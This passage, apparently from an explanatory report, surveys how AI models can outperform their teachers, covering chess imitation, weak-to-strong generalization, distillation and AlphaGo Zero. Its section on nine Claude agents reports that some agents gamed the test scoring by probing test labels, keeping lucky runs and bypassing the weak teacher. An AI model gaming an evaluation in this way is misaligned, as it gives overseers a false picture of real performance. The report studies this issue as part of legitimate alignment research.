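where p is the share of players who chose each move and n is the number of legal moves. The result is 0 if everybody plays the same move and 1 if every move is equally popular. With 30 legal moves, the position with scattered errors scores 0.44 and the one with a shared blunder scores 0.20. Average diversity fell as the rating limit rose, as the team expected.

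This evidence for their explanation is fairly weak. They compared only three rating limits and could measure diversity only in positions that occurred more than 100 times, which leaves out most of the middle of the game. The measure also can't distinguish players who agree on a blunder from players who agree on the best move.

*CHSM8* (2026), which introduces a newer chess model, provides evidence that network size was not what kept all three models near 1500. In matches, its model was about 363 rating points stronger than the model limited to 1500, but only 166 points stronger than another network that is the same size as the limited model and also reads games one character at a time. A network of this size can therefore play about 200 points better than the limited model did.

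Much stronger teachers don't necessarily help either. *CHSM8* trained copies of its model further on the moves of 14 top players, past and present. Most copies became slightly better at predicting their player's moves, but the strength of each stayed within 40 points of the original model's.

Zhang and colleagues say they have no evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not devise. *When AIs outperform the experts that train them, is that AGI?*, from the newsletter Programmable Mutter, argues that such models are better understood as a way of drawing on a group's knowledge than as a step towards general intelligence. That fits this experiment, whose models reached only about the strength of an average player on the site.

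### Experts who know different things

The proof that a faithful copy can't win assumes that every expert is equally likely to answer every question, but people write more about some subjects than others. Abreu and colleagues therefore distinguish three ways a model can surpass a group. Denoising removes scattered errors, as in chess. Selection means answering each question as the people who know the subject would. Generalization means combining what different people know to answer a question that none of them could.

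Selection can work even at a temperature of 1. For two experts, a and b, a faithful copy can beat both only if

E[(r_a − r_b)(g_a − g_b)] > 0

where r_a and r_b are the rewards they earn on a question, g_a and g_b are the chances that the answer to it in the training data comes from each of them, and E is the average over the test questions. Roughly, the experts must tend to write more about what they know better.

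Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions correctly but only 30% of questions about cryptography, and a cryptographer does the reverse. On a test split equally between the two fields, each scores 60%. If each writes 80% of the text in their own field, an imitator that faithfully copies their combined text scores 78%. If they write equally about both fields, it scores 60%, and if each writes 80% of the text in the other's field, it scores 42%.

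The condition is necessary but not sufficient. An expert who is right 90% of the time on everything might write 80% of the text, and one who is right 50% of the time might write the rest. The condition holds, but an imitator of the combined text is right 82% of the time, which is worse than the better expert.

Much human writing seems to meet the condition, with exceptions. Cunningham notes that a model will answer a question about insects like an entomologist, but may answer one about astrology like an astrologer. The people who write the most about conspiracy theories may also be the least informed about them.

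Data from paid annotators can fail the condition too, because each person may label whatever they are given. *REALM* (2026) notes that ordinary fine-tuning ignores who wrote each label, so the model learns the weakest annotators' errors. It proposes a way to estimate each annotator's reliability during training. *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that models trained on non-experts' labels performed poorly because the labels were often wrong. The company then sent the disputed examples to experts.

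### An invented world

Abreu and colleagues tested all three mechanisms on a network of facts about fictional people and places, which no existing model could have already learned. They created simulated experts, each with some true beliefs and some false ones, and had them write short paragraphs about this world. They then trained language models on the paragraphs and prompted them to complete the facts.

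In the denoising test, each expert knew a random 20% of the facts and believed something false about the rest. A model trained on 100 of these experts answered more than 80% of the questions correctly. On a typical question, about 20 experts gave the true answer, while the other 80 gave many different false ones. At a temperature of 1, the model was right only about as often as a single expert.

To test selection, the team divided the facts into 5,000 areas of expertise. Each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. With enough experts who mostly wrote about what they knew, the model came close to a perfect score. Its accuracy fell when the experts wrote more about other areas.

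Generalization was much harder. One expert might know which town a scientist was born in, and another which river runs through that town, but neither could name the river that runs through the scientist's birthplace. The model learned nearly all the single facts, yet it correctly answered only 34% of the questions that combined facts from different experts. A simple method based on which names appear together would have scored 20%. Describing the single facts in more varied language raised the model's score to 37%.

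The score rose above 60% when the model could write down the intermediate step, the name of the town. Each part of the question then required only one fact, which some expert had known. More examples of combined facts also helped, but experts can supply only the combinations they know, so a model that has learned every expert's facts may still be unable to combine them.

### How far beyond the best expert

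Cunningham had described similar mechanisms in 2023. His "noise" mechanism corresponds to denoising, except that his model averages numerical answers instead of taking a vote. Specialization corresponds to selection, and interpolation is close to generalization. He also includes priors, which might let a model find the hypothetical cycle in the position of Venus. Abreu and colleagues leave the discovery of new skills out of their scheme.

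Cunningham argues that removing noise and combining specialists can easily take a model past the best single person, but not past the best person on each question. A vote can choose only an answer that somebody gave. An average can do better, since guesses of 40 and 80 metres average to 60, which is exactly right if the true value is 60, but it keeps any error that everyone shares. A model that always finds the right specialist is only as good as that specialist.

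Interpolation can go further. Suppose one baker sells 100 slices a day of a lemon and walnut cake, and 70 when she leaves out the lemon. Another sells 100 slices a day of the same cake, and 90 when he leaves out the walnuts. Neither has tried leaving out both. A model that learned from both bakers could predict that a cake with neither ingredient would sell 60 slices a day, if the two effects add up.

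Cunningham's real examples are less clear. GPT-3 could write fairly good Catalan after seeing only about 35 million words of it, so it could presumably answer questions in Catalan that no Catalan speaker could. But somebody who spoke another language would have known the answers. As of 2023, he had not found a clear example of a question that a language model could answer but no person could.

*Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) reports an experiment in which a transformer learned a rule that interpolation provably could not recover. This removes one argument for a fixed limit on how far transformers can get from human knowledge, namely some critics' claim that they can only interpolate. The experiment doesn't show that any particular language model learns such rules from human text.

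### Whether the gains can compound

Training a second model on the answers of one that surpassed its teachers gains nothing from denoising that lowering the first model's temperature further wouldn't. In the chess position with scattered errors, copying the players and lowering the temperature to 0.5 produces a model that is right 83% of the time. Copying that model and lowering the temperature to 0.5 again produces one that is right 99% of the time, the same as a single round at 0.25. Further rounds bring the model closer to always playing the most popular move, so in the position with the shared blunder, each round makes the blunder more common.

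A complete game is more complicated, because better play leads to positions that weak players rarely reach. A second model trained on the first model's games would have more examples of these positions, but imitation provides no way to distinguish the first model's good moves in them from its bad ones.

Adding more votes from a single model also stops helping. *Think in Parallel, Answer as One* (2025) found that this happened quickly with majority voting on difficult mathematics and science questions. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) had small groups of language models discuss their answers. Discussion improved accuracy on tasks from estimating quantities in pictures to forecasting sports results, but only when the groups contained different models rather than copies of one model.

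Selection can keep improving a model only as long as new specialists or new observations keep adding knowledge. Generalization is the most likely to compound, because a conclusion drawn from two people's knowledge can become a premise for another conclusion, but errors would accumulate too. If each step is right 60% of the time and depends on the one before, a chain of three is right only about 22% of the time. To keep building on its own conclusions, a model needs some way to discard the false ones, and imitation doesn't provide one.

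*Better Literary Translation* (2026) used a 235-billion-parameter model to produce and refine translations, then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the results. After this one round, the small model beat its teacher by a modest 1.63 points on a test of translating metaphors, but it scored 70.4 to the teacher's 74.0 on another test. Because the training translations had been refined, this was more than plain imitation of the teacher.

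### Evidence from language

Zhang and colleagues also ran a small language test, in which models with between 163 million and 7 billion parameters answered questions about Wikipedia passages. The models did better at lower temperatures. This suggests that denoising works for language too, but the team did not measure how well the people who wrote the training text would have done. A closer equivalent of the chess experiment would limit the training text to writers below a known skill level.

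Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, came closer by controlling the errors in the training text. He trained small transformers from scratch on written solutions to mathematics problems, with one correct and one wrong solution to each problem. In some training sets the wrong solutions contained random errors, and in others they consistently followed a false rule.

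Models with 86 million parameters trained on text with random errors solved 52.8% of test problems when they always chose the most probable continuation. Those trained on text with the false rule solved 35.5%. Half of the solutions in the training text were correct, so even the better models only slightly surpassed their source. One reason is that none of them could do multi-step arithmetic, one of the four types of problem.

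Krestnikov also measured the correct solution's share of the total probability assigned to it and every wrong solution his error generator could have produced. A model that copied its training data perfectly would give the correct solution 50%. With random errors, the 86-million-parameter models gave it 59%, so training itself had shifted probability slightly towards the correct solution. The theory of transcendence assumes perfect copying, so it doesn't account for this gain. When four out of five solutions contained random errors, the correct one still received 36%, compared with 20% under perfect copying.

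With the false rule, the models preferred the correct solution in about 49% of comparisons, so they showed no preference for it. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the models preferred the false answer in 72% of comparisons, much as the shared blunder wins the vote in chess.

Models with up to 3 billion parameters, still far smaller than commercial systems, showed a similar contrast between random errors and a false rule. It remains unclear why models prefer the truth to random errors. Krestnikov had argued that the truth is simpler to encode than a collection of errors, but he withdrew two experiments as evidence for this after better measurements did not support it.

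Pooling also improves forecasts. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) combined the predictions of several language models on 94 questions about events after their training data ended. The combination beat each individual model, mainly because the models made different errors. But a prediction market, where people bet on the outcomes, outperformed each model by a factor of 1.6 to 2.6, even when the comparison used the market's estimate from the date that model's data ended. The models had no access to news, so combining them could not add information about what had happened since.

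The most popular choice may not be a good one where no single answer is right, as in fiction. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) found that professional writers use less predictable words than language models do, and that the models' stories tended to be slightly better when they were less predictable. Lowering the temperature would push a model towards the generic writing it already produces too often.

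More training on good examples can help instead. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) asked 28 writers, nearly all from graduate writing programmes, and three language models to imitate 50 acclaimed authors in short passages. The writers also served as expert judges in blind comparisons. They preferred the human passages 82.7% of the time when the models had only instructions and examples, but preferred the AI passages 62% of the time after the researchers fine-tuned models on each author's complete works. The fine-tuned models beat other imitators, but the study did not compare them with the authors they imitated.

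## Can a weaker supervisor train a stronger model?

A strong model can outperform a weak teacher even if it trains only on that teacher's answers. Researchers call this weak-to-strong generalization. The term comes from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), in which a team at OpenAI studied how people could train AI systems more capable than themselves. Such systems were rare in 2023, so the team used a small language model in place of the people and a much larger one in place of the more capable system.

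### The original experiments

The team trained the small model on a task using correct answers, or labels. The small model then labelled a new set of examples, making some mistakes, and the team trained a large base model on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct labels. All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and training the largest took about ten million times as much computation as training the smallest.

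The team measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the student's score when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 72% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has gained 12 of the 20 points between the teacher and the ceiling, so the PGR is 0.6. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means the weak labels worked as well as correct ones.

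Students beat their teachers with almost every combination of models, but by how much depended on the task.

| Task | Typical PGR |
|---|---|
| 22 sets of questions about language, common sense and ethics | Above 0.2 even with very weak teachers, and often above 0.5 for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest teachers, but sometimes above 0.4 when teacher and student were close in size |
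| Predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer | About 0.1, and almost never above 0.2 |

The third task is the closest to how companies use human judgements to train chatbots, and it had the worst results.

On chess puzzles, the performance gap recovered (PGR) fell as the student got larger. Training a chain of models partly solved this. The smallest model trained a somewhat larger one, which then labelled puzzles for a third, and so on up to the largest. The chain helped only a little on the language tasks and not at all on predicting people's preferences.

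### Why a student can beat its labels

Suppose a teacher sorts 1,000 film reviews into favourable and unfavourable ones and gets a random 400 wrong. A large base model was trained on so many reviews that it can already tell praise from criticism, so it only has to learn that the labels mark this distinction. The rule "praise means favourable" matches 600 of the labels and the opposite rule matches 400, so training favours the first. To match the other 400 labels, the model would have to memorise individual reviews. If it follows the rule instead, it classifies every review correctly, although only 60% of its training labels were right. The correct labels outweigh the wrong ones as in a majority vote, except that the votes come from different examples instead of different people.

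Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, turned this idea into a theorem about numerical answers. They call the average squared difference between the student's answers and the teacher's the misfit, and they prove that under certain conditions

student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

In other words, the student fails to copy only its teacher's mistakes. In an invented example, two teachers estimate the weight in kilograms of one, two, three and four identical boxes. The student can represent only straight lines, so it learns the line that best fits its teacher's estimates.

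| Boxes | True weight | Teacher A | Student of A | Teacher B | Student of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 13 | 11 | 13 | 12 |
| 2 | 20 | 19 | 21 | 21 | 22 |
| 3 | 30 | 29 | 31 | 31 | 32 |
| 4 | 40 | 43 | 41 | 43 | 42 |
| Average squared error | | 5 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

Teacher A's estimates zigzag around the truth. No straight line can follow the zigzag, so the student leaves most of it out. The misfit is 4, and the student's error is 5 − 4 = 1. Teacher B's errors are the same size as A's on every row, but all in the same direction. A straight line can copy most of them, so the misfit is only 1 and the student's error is 4.

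The proof applies Pythagoras's theorem. Every possible set of four answers is a point in space, and the straight lines form a flat surface that contains the truth. The student is the point on that surface closest to the teacher, so the line between them meets the surface at a right angle. The squared distance from the teacher to the truth therefore equals the squared distance from the teacher to the student plus the squared distance from the student to the truth.

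The theorem requires that the student can represent the truth. A student that had to give the same answer for every number of boxes would learn to say 26 from Teacher A. Its misfit would be 129, but its error would be 126. Disagreement with a weak teacher is therefore a good sign only if the student can get the right answer. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extended the result to tasks in which the student chooses between categories, like most of the tasks in the original experiments.

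Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, show that a teacher's accuracy is a poor guide to how useful the teacher will be. In one example, the teachers' average squared error is 5 in two cases, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The difference depends only on whether the student can represent the larger part of the teachers' error.

They also prove that unlabelled data, no matter how much there is, can't always show which teacher is better for a student. Teacher B's estimates would look the same if every load weighed 2 kilograms more, in which case B would be the better teacher. A few correct labels can determine which teacher is better, just as weighing one load would reveal most of B's error.

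### Mistakes that students copy

The students in the original experiments copied some of their teachers' mistakes. A student that was always right would agree with its teacher as often as the teacher was right, but these students often agreed with their teachers more than that. Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to copy them.

If the teacher labelling film reviews had marked every review that mentions ticket prices as unfavourable, the student could easily have learned to do the same. More labels from this teacher would only have made the false rule clearer.

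Training for too long can also make a student worse. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy at predicting people's preferences often rose at first and then fell before it had seen all the examples once. On the language tasks, stopping training at the best point would have raised the PGR by about 0.15, but Burns and colleagues could find that point only by checking against correct labels.

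Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, found a similar effect from the number of labels. In their simple linear model, the student has the same abilities as its teacher and trains in the same way. With too few labels, the student learns too little. With a great many, it can reproduce the teacher completely, including the noise from the teacher's own training. With a number in between, it can learn the main pattern without most of the noise, and so beat the teacher. They cite an experimental study of language models by Busbridge and colleagues (2025), in which more labels from a weak teacher eventually removed the student's advantage.

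*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses bounds on the student's error to support the same advice about training. It adds that the teacher's confidence should match how often it is right.

Burns and colleagues reduced the copying by also rewarding the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the labels. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. The same change made results slightly worse for smaller students, presumably because their own answers were less reliable.

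A weak model can make mistakes by relying on coincidences in its training data. Cows usually stand on grass in photographs and camels on sand, so the model may partly rely on the background to tell them apart. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) studied such cases in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* In their mathematical model, a student with enough labels always surpasses its teacher if unusual backgrounds are equally common in the teacher's training data and the student's. If they are more common in one than the other, the student may not surpass its teacher even with unlimited labels.

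Experiments with real images supported this. The team then improved the results by training the student a second time on only the examples where it was most confident. This didn't require information about which backgrounds were unusual.

### Learning when to trust the teacher

A student would copy fewer of its teacher's mistakes if the worst labels were removed before training. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) does this with a small network that predicts which of the teacher's answers are right.

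The team first gives the teacher questions with known answers and marks each of its answers right or wrong. They train the small network to predict the mark from the teacher's internal activity at the end of each answer. The teacher then answers new questions, and the network scores each answer from 0 to 1. The student trains only on the highest-scoring answers.

The network can find a few good labels among many bad ones. One teacher solved only 6.9% of chess puzzles, but 95% of the moves the network selected from that teacher's answers were right. The table gives the accuracy of three students with 8 to 14 billion parameters, whose teachers had 0.6 to 1.7 billion.

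| | General knowledge | Competition mathematics | Chess puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 52.6% | 4.3% | 6.9% |
| Student before training | 79.4% | 18.9% | 0% |
| Trained on unfiltered labels | 86.0% | 26.0% | 38.1% |
| Trained on filtered labels | 87.1% | 26.6% | 44.1% |
| Trained on correct labels | 87.0% | 27.4% | 39.9% |

PGR can be high even when the student has learned nothing from its teacher. On general knowledge, the student was so much better than its teacher that its PGR would have been 0.78 before training. Uzunoğlu and colleagues measure progress from the untrained student's score instead. By that measure, training on the unfiltered labels achieved 87% of the gain from training on correct labels, and training on the filtered labels achieved all of it.

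In chess, the student did better with filtered labels than with correct ones, mainly because the network had selected more useful puzzles. The student scored 43.6%, almost as high as before, when it was trained on those same puzzles with the official solutions instead of the teacher's moves. Stockfish also rated some of the teacher's "wrong" moves above the official solutions. Filtering worked less well for another family of models, whose largest student scored 41.5% with filtered labels and 54.5% with correct ones.

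The gains can build on each other. When each student became the teacher of a larger one, the last student in the chain solved 48.2% of the puzzles, compared with 44.1% when it learned directly from the weakest teacher. But the networks that filtered each teacher's moves learned from puzzles with known solutions, so the chain depended on correct answers as well as weak teachers. These filtering networks also worked less well on kinds of tasks they weren't trained on, so developers can't train them where answers are easy to check and then use them everywhere.

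### Transferring the difference between two weak models

In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) teach the student the difference between two weak models, one better than the other, instead of having it copy the weak teacher's answers.

The student writes its own answer to a problem. At each token, three models whose weights don't change give a score to every possible next token. They are the two weak models and a copy of the student from before training. The method combines their scores into a target:

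target = student + α(better − worse)

where α sets how much the difference counts. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards those that the target implies. Suppose the next token could begin either a correct step or a wrong one.

| | Score of correct step | Score of wrong step | Probability of correct step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Better weak model | 0.5 | 1 | 38% |
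| Worse weak model | −1 | 1.5 | 8% |
| Target, with α = 1 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 88% |

Both weak models score the wrong step higher than the correct one, so copying either would make the student worse. But the better model does so by a smaller margin, so subtracting the worse model's scores from the better one's and adding the result to the student's own scores makes the correct step much more likely.

This is the same idea as the delta learning hypothesis of Geng and colleagues, but their student learned from complete answers that the teachers wrote. Here, the student gets a correction at every token of its own answer, so the feedback is more detailed and applies to the mistakes it makes. As in delta learning, the difference may also include habits of style. Setting α too high lowered the student's scores on most tests.

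Yu and colleagues tried the method on a student with 8 billion parameters, which averaged 17.0% on four sets of competition mathematics problems. Using a pair of ordinary models with 4 billion and 0.6 billion parameters, which averaged 14.9% and 1.7%, raised its score to 23.0%. When the pair was instead a single 4-billion-parameter model, given a correct hint in one case and a wrong hint in the other, the student reached 18.4%. This version needs correct solutions to make the hints.

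The student improved far more, to 51.8%, when the better model had gone through reinforcement learning on mathematics and the worse one was the same model before that training. The better model was smaller than the student but averaged 48.8%, much higher than the student before training. Most of the new skill had come from the small model's practice, which takes less compute than giving the large model the same practice. Still, the student surpassed its teacher, while a student that copied the better model directly reached 46.5%.

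### Students that surpass their teachers in distillation

Developers usually distil a strong model into a weaker one, but a student can surpass its teacher even when the two have the same design. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains this with a linear model. The teacher's training leaves random noise in its weights, and a student trained on the teacher's answers can filter out part of this noise while keeping the main pattern. The gain from removing noise can't exceed the amount by which the noise had worsened the teacher's performance.

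Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *A Stronger Teacher Within*, built a stronger teacher from the student. They used mixture-of-experts models, which pass each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. They made a copy of the student that used more sub-networks per token. This copy initially performed worse because those sub-networks had not learned to work together. Training it to match the original restored its performance, and reinforcement learning then made it better than the original. Finally, they distilled the copy into the original, which still used only a few sub-networks per token.

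The resulting student often surpassed its teacher. The final step deliberately exaggerated the changes that had made the teacher better than the original model, so the student could go further in the same direction instead of simply copying the teacher. As with the two weak models, the student learned from a difference, which existed here because reinforcement learning had already improved the teacher.

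### Nine AI agents work on the problem

In April 2026, Anthropic reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) that AI agents had found much better ways to train a strong model with a weak one. The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student had 4 billion, and both predicted which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, sharing their findings, and reached 0.97. The agents worked a total of 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000.

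One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates how likely the teacher's label is to be wrong for each example and combines that estimate with the student's prediction. Suppose the teacher labels A as the answer people prefer and is right about 60% of such examples, while the student gives B an 80% chance of being preferred. The odds on B are 4 to 1 before the teacher's label is taken into account and about 2.7 to 1 after, so the method gives B a probability of 73%. The student trains on these corrected labels, and the method then uses the improved student to correct them again.

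Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) tested two of the agents' methods on other tasks, adjusting the settings but not the methods. The best method reached 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code, about twice the result of the best method that people had tuned. The second reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse at checking code. It relied heavily on the student's own first guesses, which were much less accurate for code.

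The team also tried the label-correcting method on Claude Sonnet 4, using the company's normal training system. The improvement was 0.5 points, which could easily have been due to chance. They think the base model's preferences between answers were too weak to correct the labels. They tried only one simple way of asking for those preferences, so a better one might have worked.

The 0.97 figure probably overstates how good the best method is. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, and each time they received a score based on the test set's correct labels. Some agents trained many versions of a model that differed only by chance, kept the one with the best score and used it to train the next model. Others changed one prediction at a time to find out its correct label. On the coding task, agents ran the code to see whether it worked, which made the teacher unnecessary. Anthropic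 disqualified entries that used such shortcuts.

The good result on mathematics is harder to dismiss because the agents had not developed the method on that task. The method trains a student without correct labels, but even when the agents searched honestly, they found it by comparing hundreds of attempts using scores that somebody had calculated from correct labels. Developers could use this approach for abilities that people lack only if methods developed on tasks with checkable answers also work when nobody can check the answers.

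### New ability or existing ability

Burns and colleagues expected weak labels to draw out what a strong model already knew, without teaching it anything new. Their results fit this expectation. On many of the language tasks, their largest models did about as well with five examples in the prompt as after fine-tuning, so it took little to get them to use what they knew.

Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, show mathematically why drawing out an ability can take so few labels. Suppose 10,000 numbers describe each example, and only one particular combination of them matters for the task. If earlier training has narrowed the student's search to a region of 100 dimensions containing this combination, the student needs roughly 100^1.5, or 1,000, of the teacher's labels to find it. Without that head start, a learner would need at least about 10,000. Both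 figures leave out constants and slowly growing factors. In this proof, however, the teacher's accuracy limits the student's, so the proof better explains how a student learns quickly from a weak teacher than how it surpasses one.

The evidence that students gain new abilities is less clear. The student models trained by Uzunoğlu and colleagues went from solving no chess puzzles to solving up to 48%, but they may have scored zero at first only because they hadn't learned how to write down a move. In experiments by Yu and colleagues, the student's average score over 32 attempts at each problem rose. It could have solved problems it never could before, or solved more reliably those it had sometimes got right. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives models new abilities because its gains can be explained in the same two ways.

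If weak supervision mainly draws out existing ability, it helps with only part of the problem of training AI beyond human level. People could use it to get good work from a model on tasks they can't do themselves, but only if the model had already learned how to do them some other way. PGR doesn't measure whether models are gaining new ability, because it takes the student's ceiling as given. A series of students could each have a PGR of 1 while their ceilings rose more and more slowly.

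### Whether small models can stand in for people

Burns and colleagues pointed out two ways in which their experiments may have been easier than the real problem. First, a large model has read so much human writing that it may be very good at predicting what people would say, including their mistakes. It has had much less opportunity to learn the peculiar mistakes of a small language model. A student may therefore find it easier to imitate a human teacher's errors, which the training is meant to prevent, than to answer correctly.

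Second, people can do most of the tasks in the experiments well, and the large model was trained on text people wrote. It had in effect already seen good answers, so the weak labels only had to draw out what it had learned. Nobody has written good answers to questions that no person can answer, so although a model might have worked out how to answer them, that knowledge could be harder to draw out.

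Unlike a small model that only supplies labels, people can also explain their reasons, decline to answer, look things up or use another AI system to check an answer. But a developer can't read a person's internal activity to predict when that person is wrong, as *Trust Functions* does with a model. A filter for human labels would have to use other clues, such as how confident people are or whether they agree, and people who share a misconception can confidently agree on a wrong answer.

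Experiments could come closer to the real case by using human teachers who are bad at a task that other people can check. Burns and colleagues suggested having third graders provide the labels.

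## Does practice with feedback add new skill?

Weak supervision seems mostly to draw out abilities a model already has, so a learner needs another source of new abilities to go far beyond its teachers. It could start from what its teachers do, try something different and keep whatever scores better. The score would then determine what it can learn beyond that starting point.

### Departing from a teacher

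Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2015), in *Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher*, worked out how a program can surpass its teacher in tasks that involve many connected decisions. One of their examples is the landing page of a busy website, where an existing program does a reasonable job of choosing which items to show, how large to make them and which colours to use. A learner that only imitated this program would be useless, since the owners could keep the old one.

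In this method, the learner starts a task by itself and stops partway through. It tries every choice available at that point and completes the task from each, sometimes following the teacher and sometimes its own current habits. It then becomes more likely to make the choice that led to the best score. The learner varies its own behaviour, and the teacher helps to show how each variation might turn out.

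What the learner learns depends on who starts the task and who finishes it. If the teacher starts it, the learner never encounters the situations that its own mistakes lead to, so it doesn't learn to recover from them. If a poor teacher always finishes it, good choices can look bad. For example, a chess sacrifice seems pointless if the player who takes over doesn't know how to follow it up. If the learner always finishes, it gets no help from the teacher and has to rely on ordinary reinforcement learning, which is much harder.

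Chang and colleagues tested this on sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. For each word, the learner had to identify the other word it depends on grammatically. The table gives the share of words the learner got right when it started each sentence itself.

| Who finished the sentence in training | Ideal teacher | Mediocre teacher | Teacher that chose at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the teacher | 90.7% | 87.1% | 75.8% |
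| Teacher or learner, with equal chances | 90.5% | 90.2% | 89.4% |
| Always the learner | 86.9% | 86.8% | 87.5% |

When the teacher and learner shared the work, the teacher's ability hardly mattered. But the learner always had a reliable score, because the training data included the correct analysis of every sentence.

Chang and colleagues also proved that the learner ends up either much better than its teacher, or about as good and close to a point where changing any single decision wouldn't help. Such a point can be far from the best solution. Suppose a web page would be better with both a larger photograph and shorter text, but either change alone makes it worse. A learner that tests one change at a time will keep the old page. In the worst case, the number of steps needed to reach a point where no single change helps doubles with each extra decision, so a task with 30 decisions could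 take about a billion steps.

*Learning to Generate Better Than Your LLM* (2023) adapted the method to language models. The model learns with a teacher's guidance for a set number of rounds and then switches to reinforcement learning, instead of mixing the two throughout.

### Go with and without human games

DeepMind's Go programs show how much a learner can gain from practice, and whether it needs a teacher at all. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the original AlphaGo. DeepMind first trained a network on 30 million positions from games that people had played online, until it could predict the human move 57% of the time. A copy of this network then played against earlier versions of itself, and training made the moves that led to wins more likely. The copy won more than 80% of its games against the original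 network, which had only learned to imitate people.

The human games were still useful. AlphaGo chose its moves by looking ahead, and it played better when the weaker imitation network suggested which moves to consider than when the self-play network did. The team thought this was because people consider a range of promising moves, whereas the self-play network concentrated on the single best one.

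Self-play also supplied data that the human games could not. AlphaGo needed a second network to estimate who was winning. When trained on complete human games, this network memorised the results, because positions from the same game are nearly identical and share one outcome. It did much better on new positions after training on 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game.

AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, and a later version beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016. In October 2017, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, introduced AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games. It was given the rules and began by playing at random.

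After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version that had beaten Lee, which DeepMind had trained for several months. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat the older program 100–0. The team then trained a larger AlphaGo Zero for 40 days on 29 million games. The table compares this larger program with its predecessors. A player rated 200 points above an opponent wins about 75% of their games.

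| Program | Human games in training | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat Fan Hui | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | No | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without looking ahead | No | 3,055 |

The team also trained a network of the same design only to imitate human games. It correctly predicted 54.3% of professionals' moves, compared with 49.0% for the network that had taught itself for three days. But the self-taught program was beating the imitator within the first 24 hours of training. Once a learner is better than its teachers, some of its disagreements with them are improvements, but these count as errors in a test of imitation.

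AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the standard sequences that professionals play in the corners, and eventually preferred variations that nobody had known. It learned in a different order from people. It took a long time to learn "ladders", a way of capturing stones that human beginners pick up almost at once.

Silver and Hassabis (2017) wrote in DeepMind's announcement of AlphaGo Zero that it was more powerful than earlier versions because it was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". The results show that human games were unnecessary, but not that they had held the earlier versions back. The closest comparison is AlphaGo Master, which used the same learning method but started from human games. AlphaGo Zero beat it 89–11. But Master also used hand-designed board features and an older way of evaluating positions, so the match doesn't isolate the effect of the human games.

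### How search trains the network

AlphaGo Zero improved by learning from a stronger player, which was itself with more time to think. Its network looks at a position and gives each possible move a probability. It also estimates the result of the game, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Before choosing a move, the program explores 1,600 possible continuations. At each step of a continuation it picks the move with the highest value of

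Q + cP√N / (1 + n)

where Q is the average estimate for positions it has reached through that move, P is the probability the network gave the move, N is the number of continuations explored from this position, n is the number that used this move, and c is a constant. The search begins by following the network's first impressions. As it tries a move more often, the second term shrinks and the move's results matter more.

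Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 80% and move B 20%, but looking ahead shows that positions after A are worth 0.1 on average and those after B 0.5. If c is 1, the search will try A about 18 times and B about 82 times in 100 continuations. The program therefore usually plays B, although the network gave A the higher probability.

The program plays both sides of a game this way, and the rules determine who won. Training then adjusts the network to reduce the penalty

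(z − v)² − Σ π log p

where z is the actual result, v is the network's estimate of it, π is the share of the search that went to each move and p is the probability the network gave that move. (The full version has a small extra term that discourages large weights.) In the example, the network's probability for B moves from 20% towards 82%. The improved network then guides the next search, which starts from better first impressions and finds better moves again.

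The second part of this penalty is also used to train language models on human text. AlphaGo Zero's network also learns by imitation, but its teacher improves whenever the network does. By the end of training, the moves the network chose without looking ahead were nearly as good as those of AlphaGo Fan, which looked ahead using 176 graphics processors.

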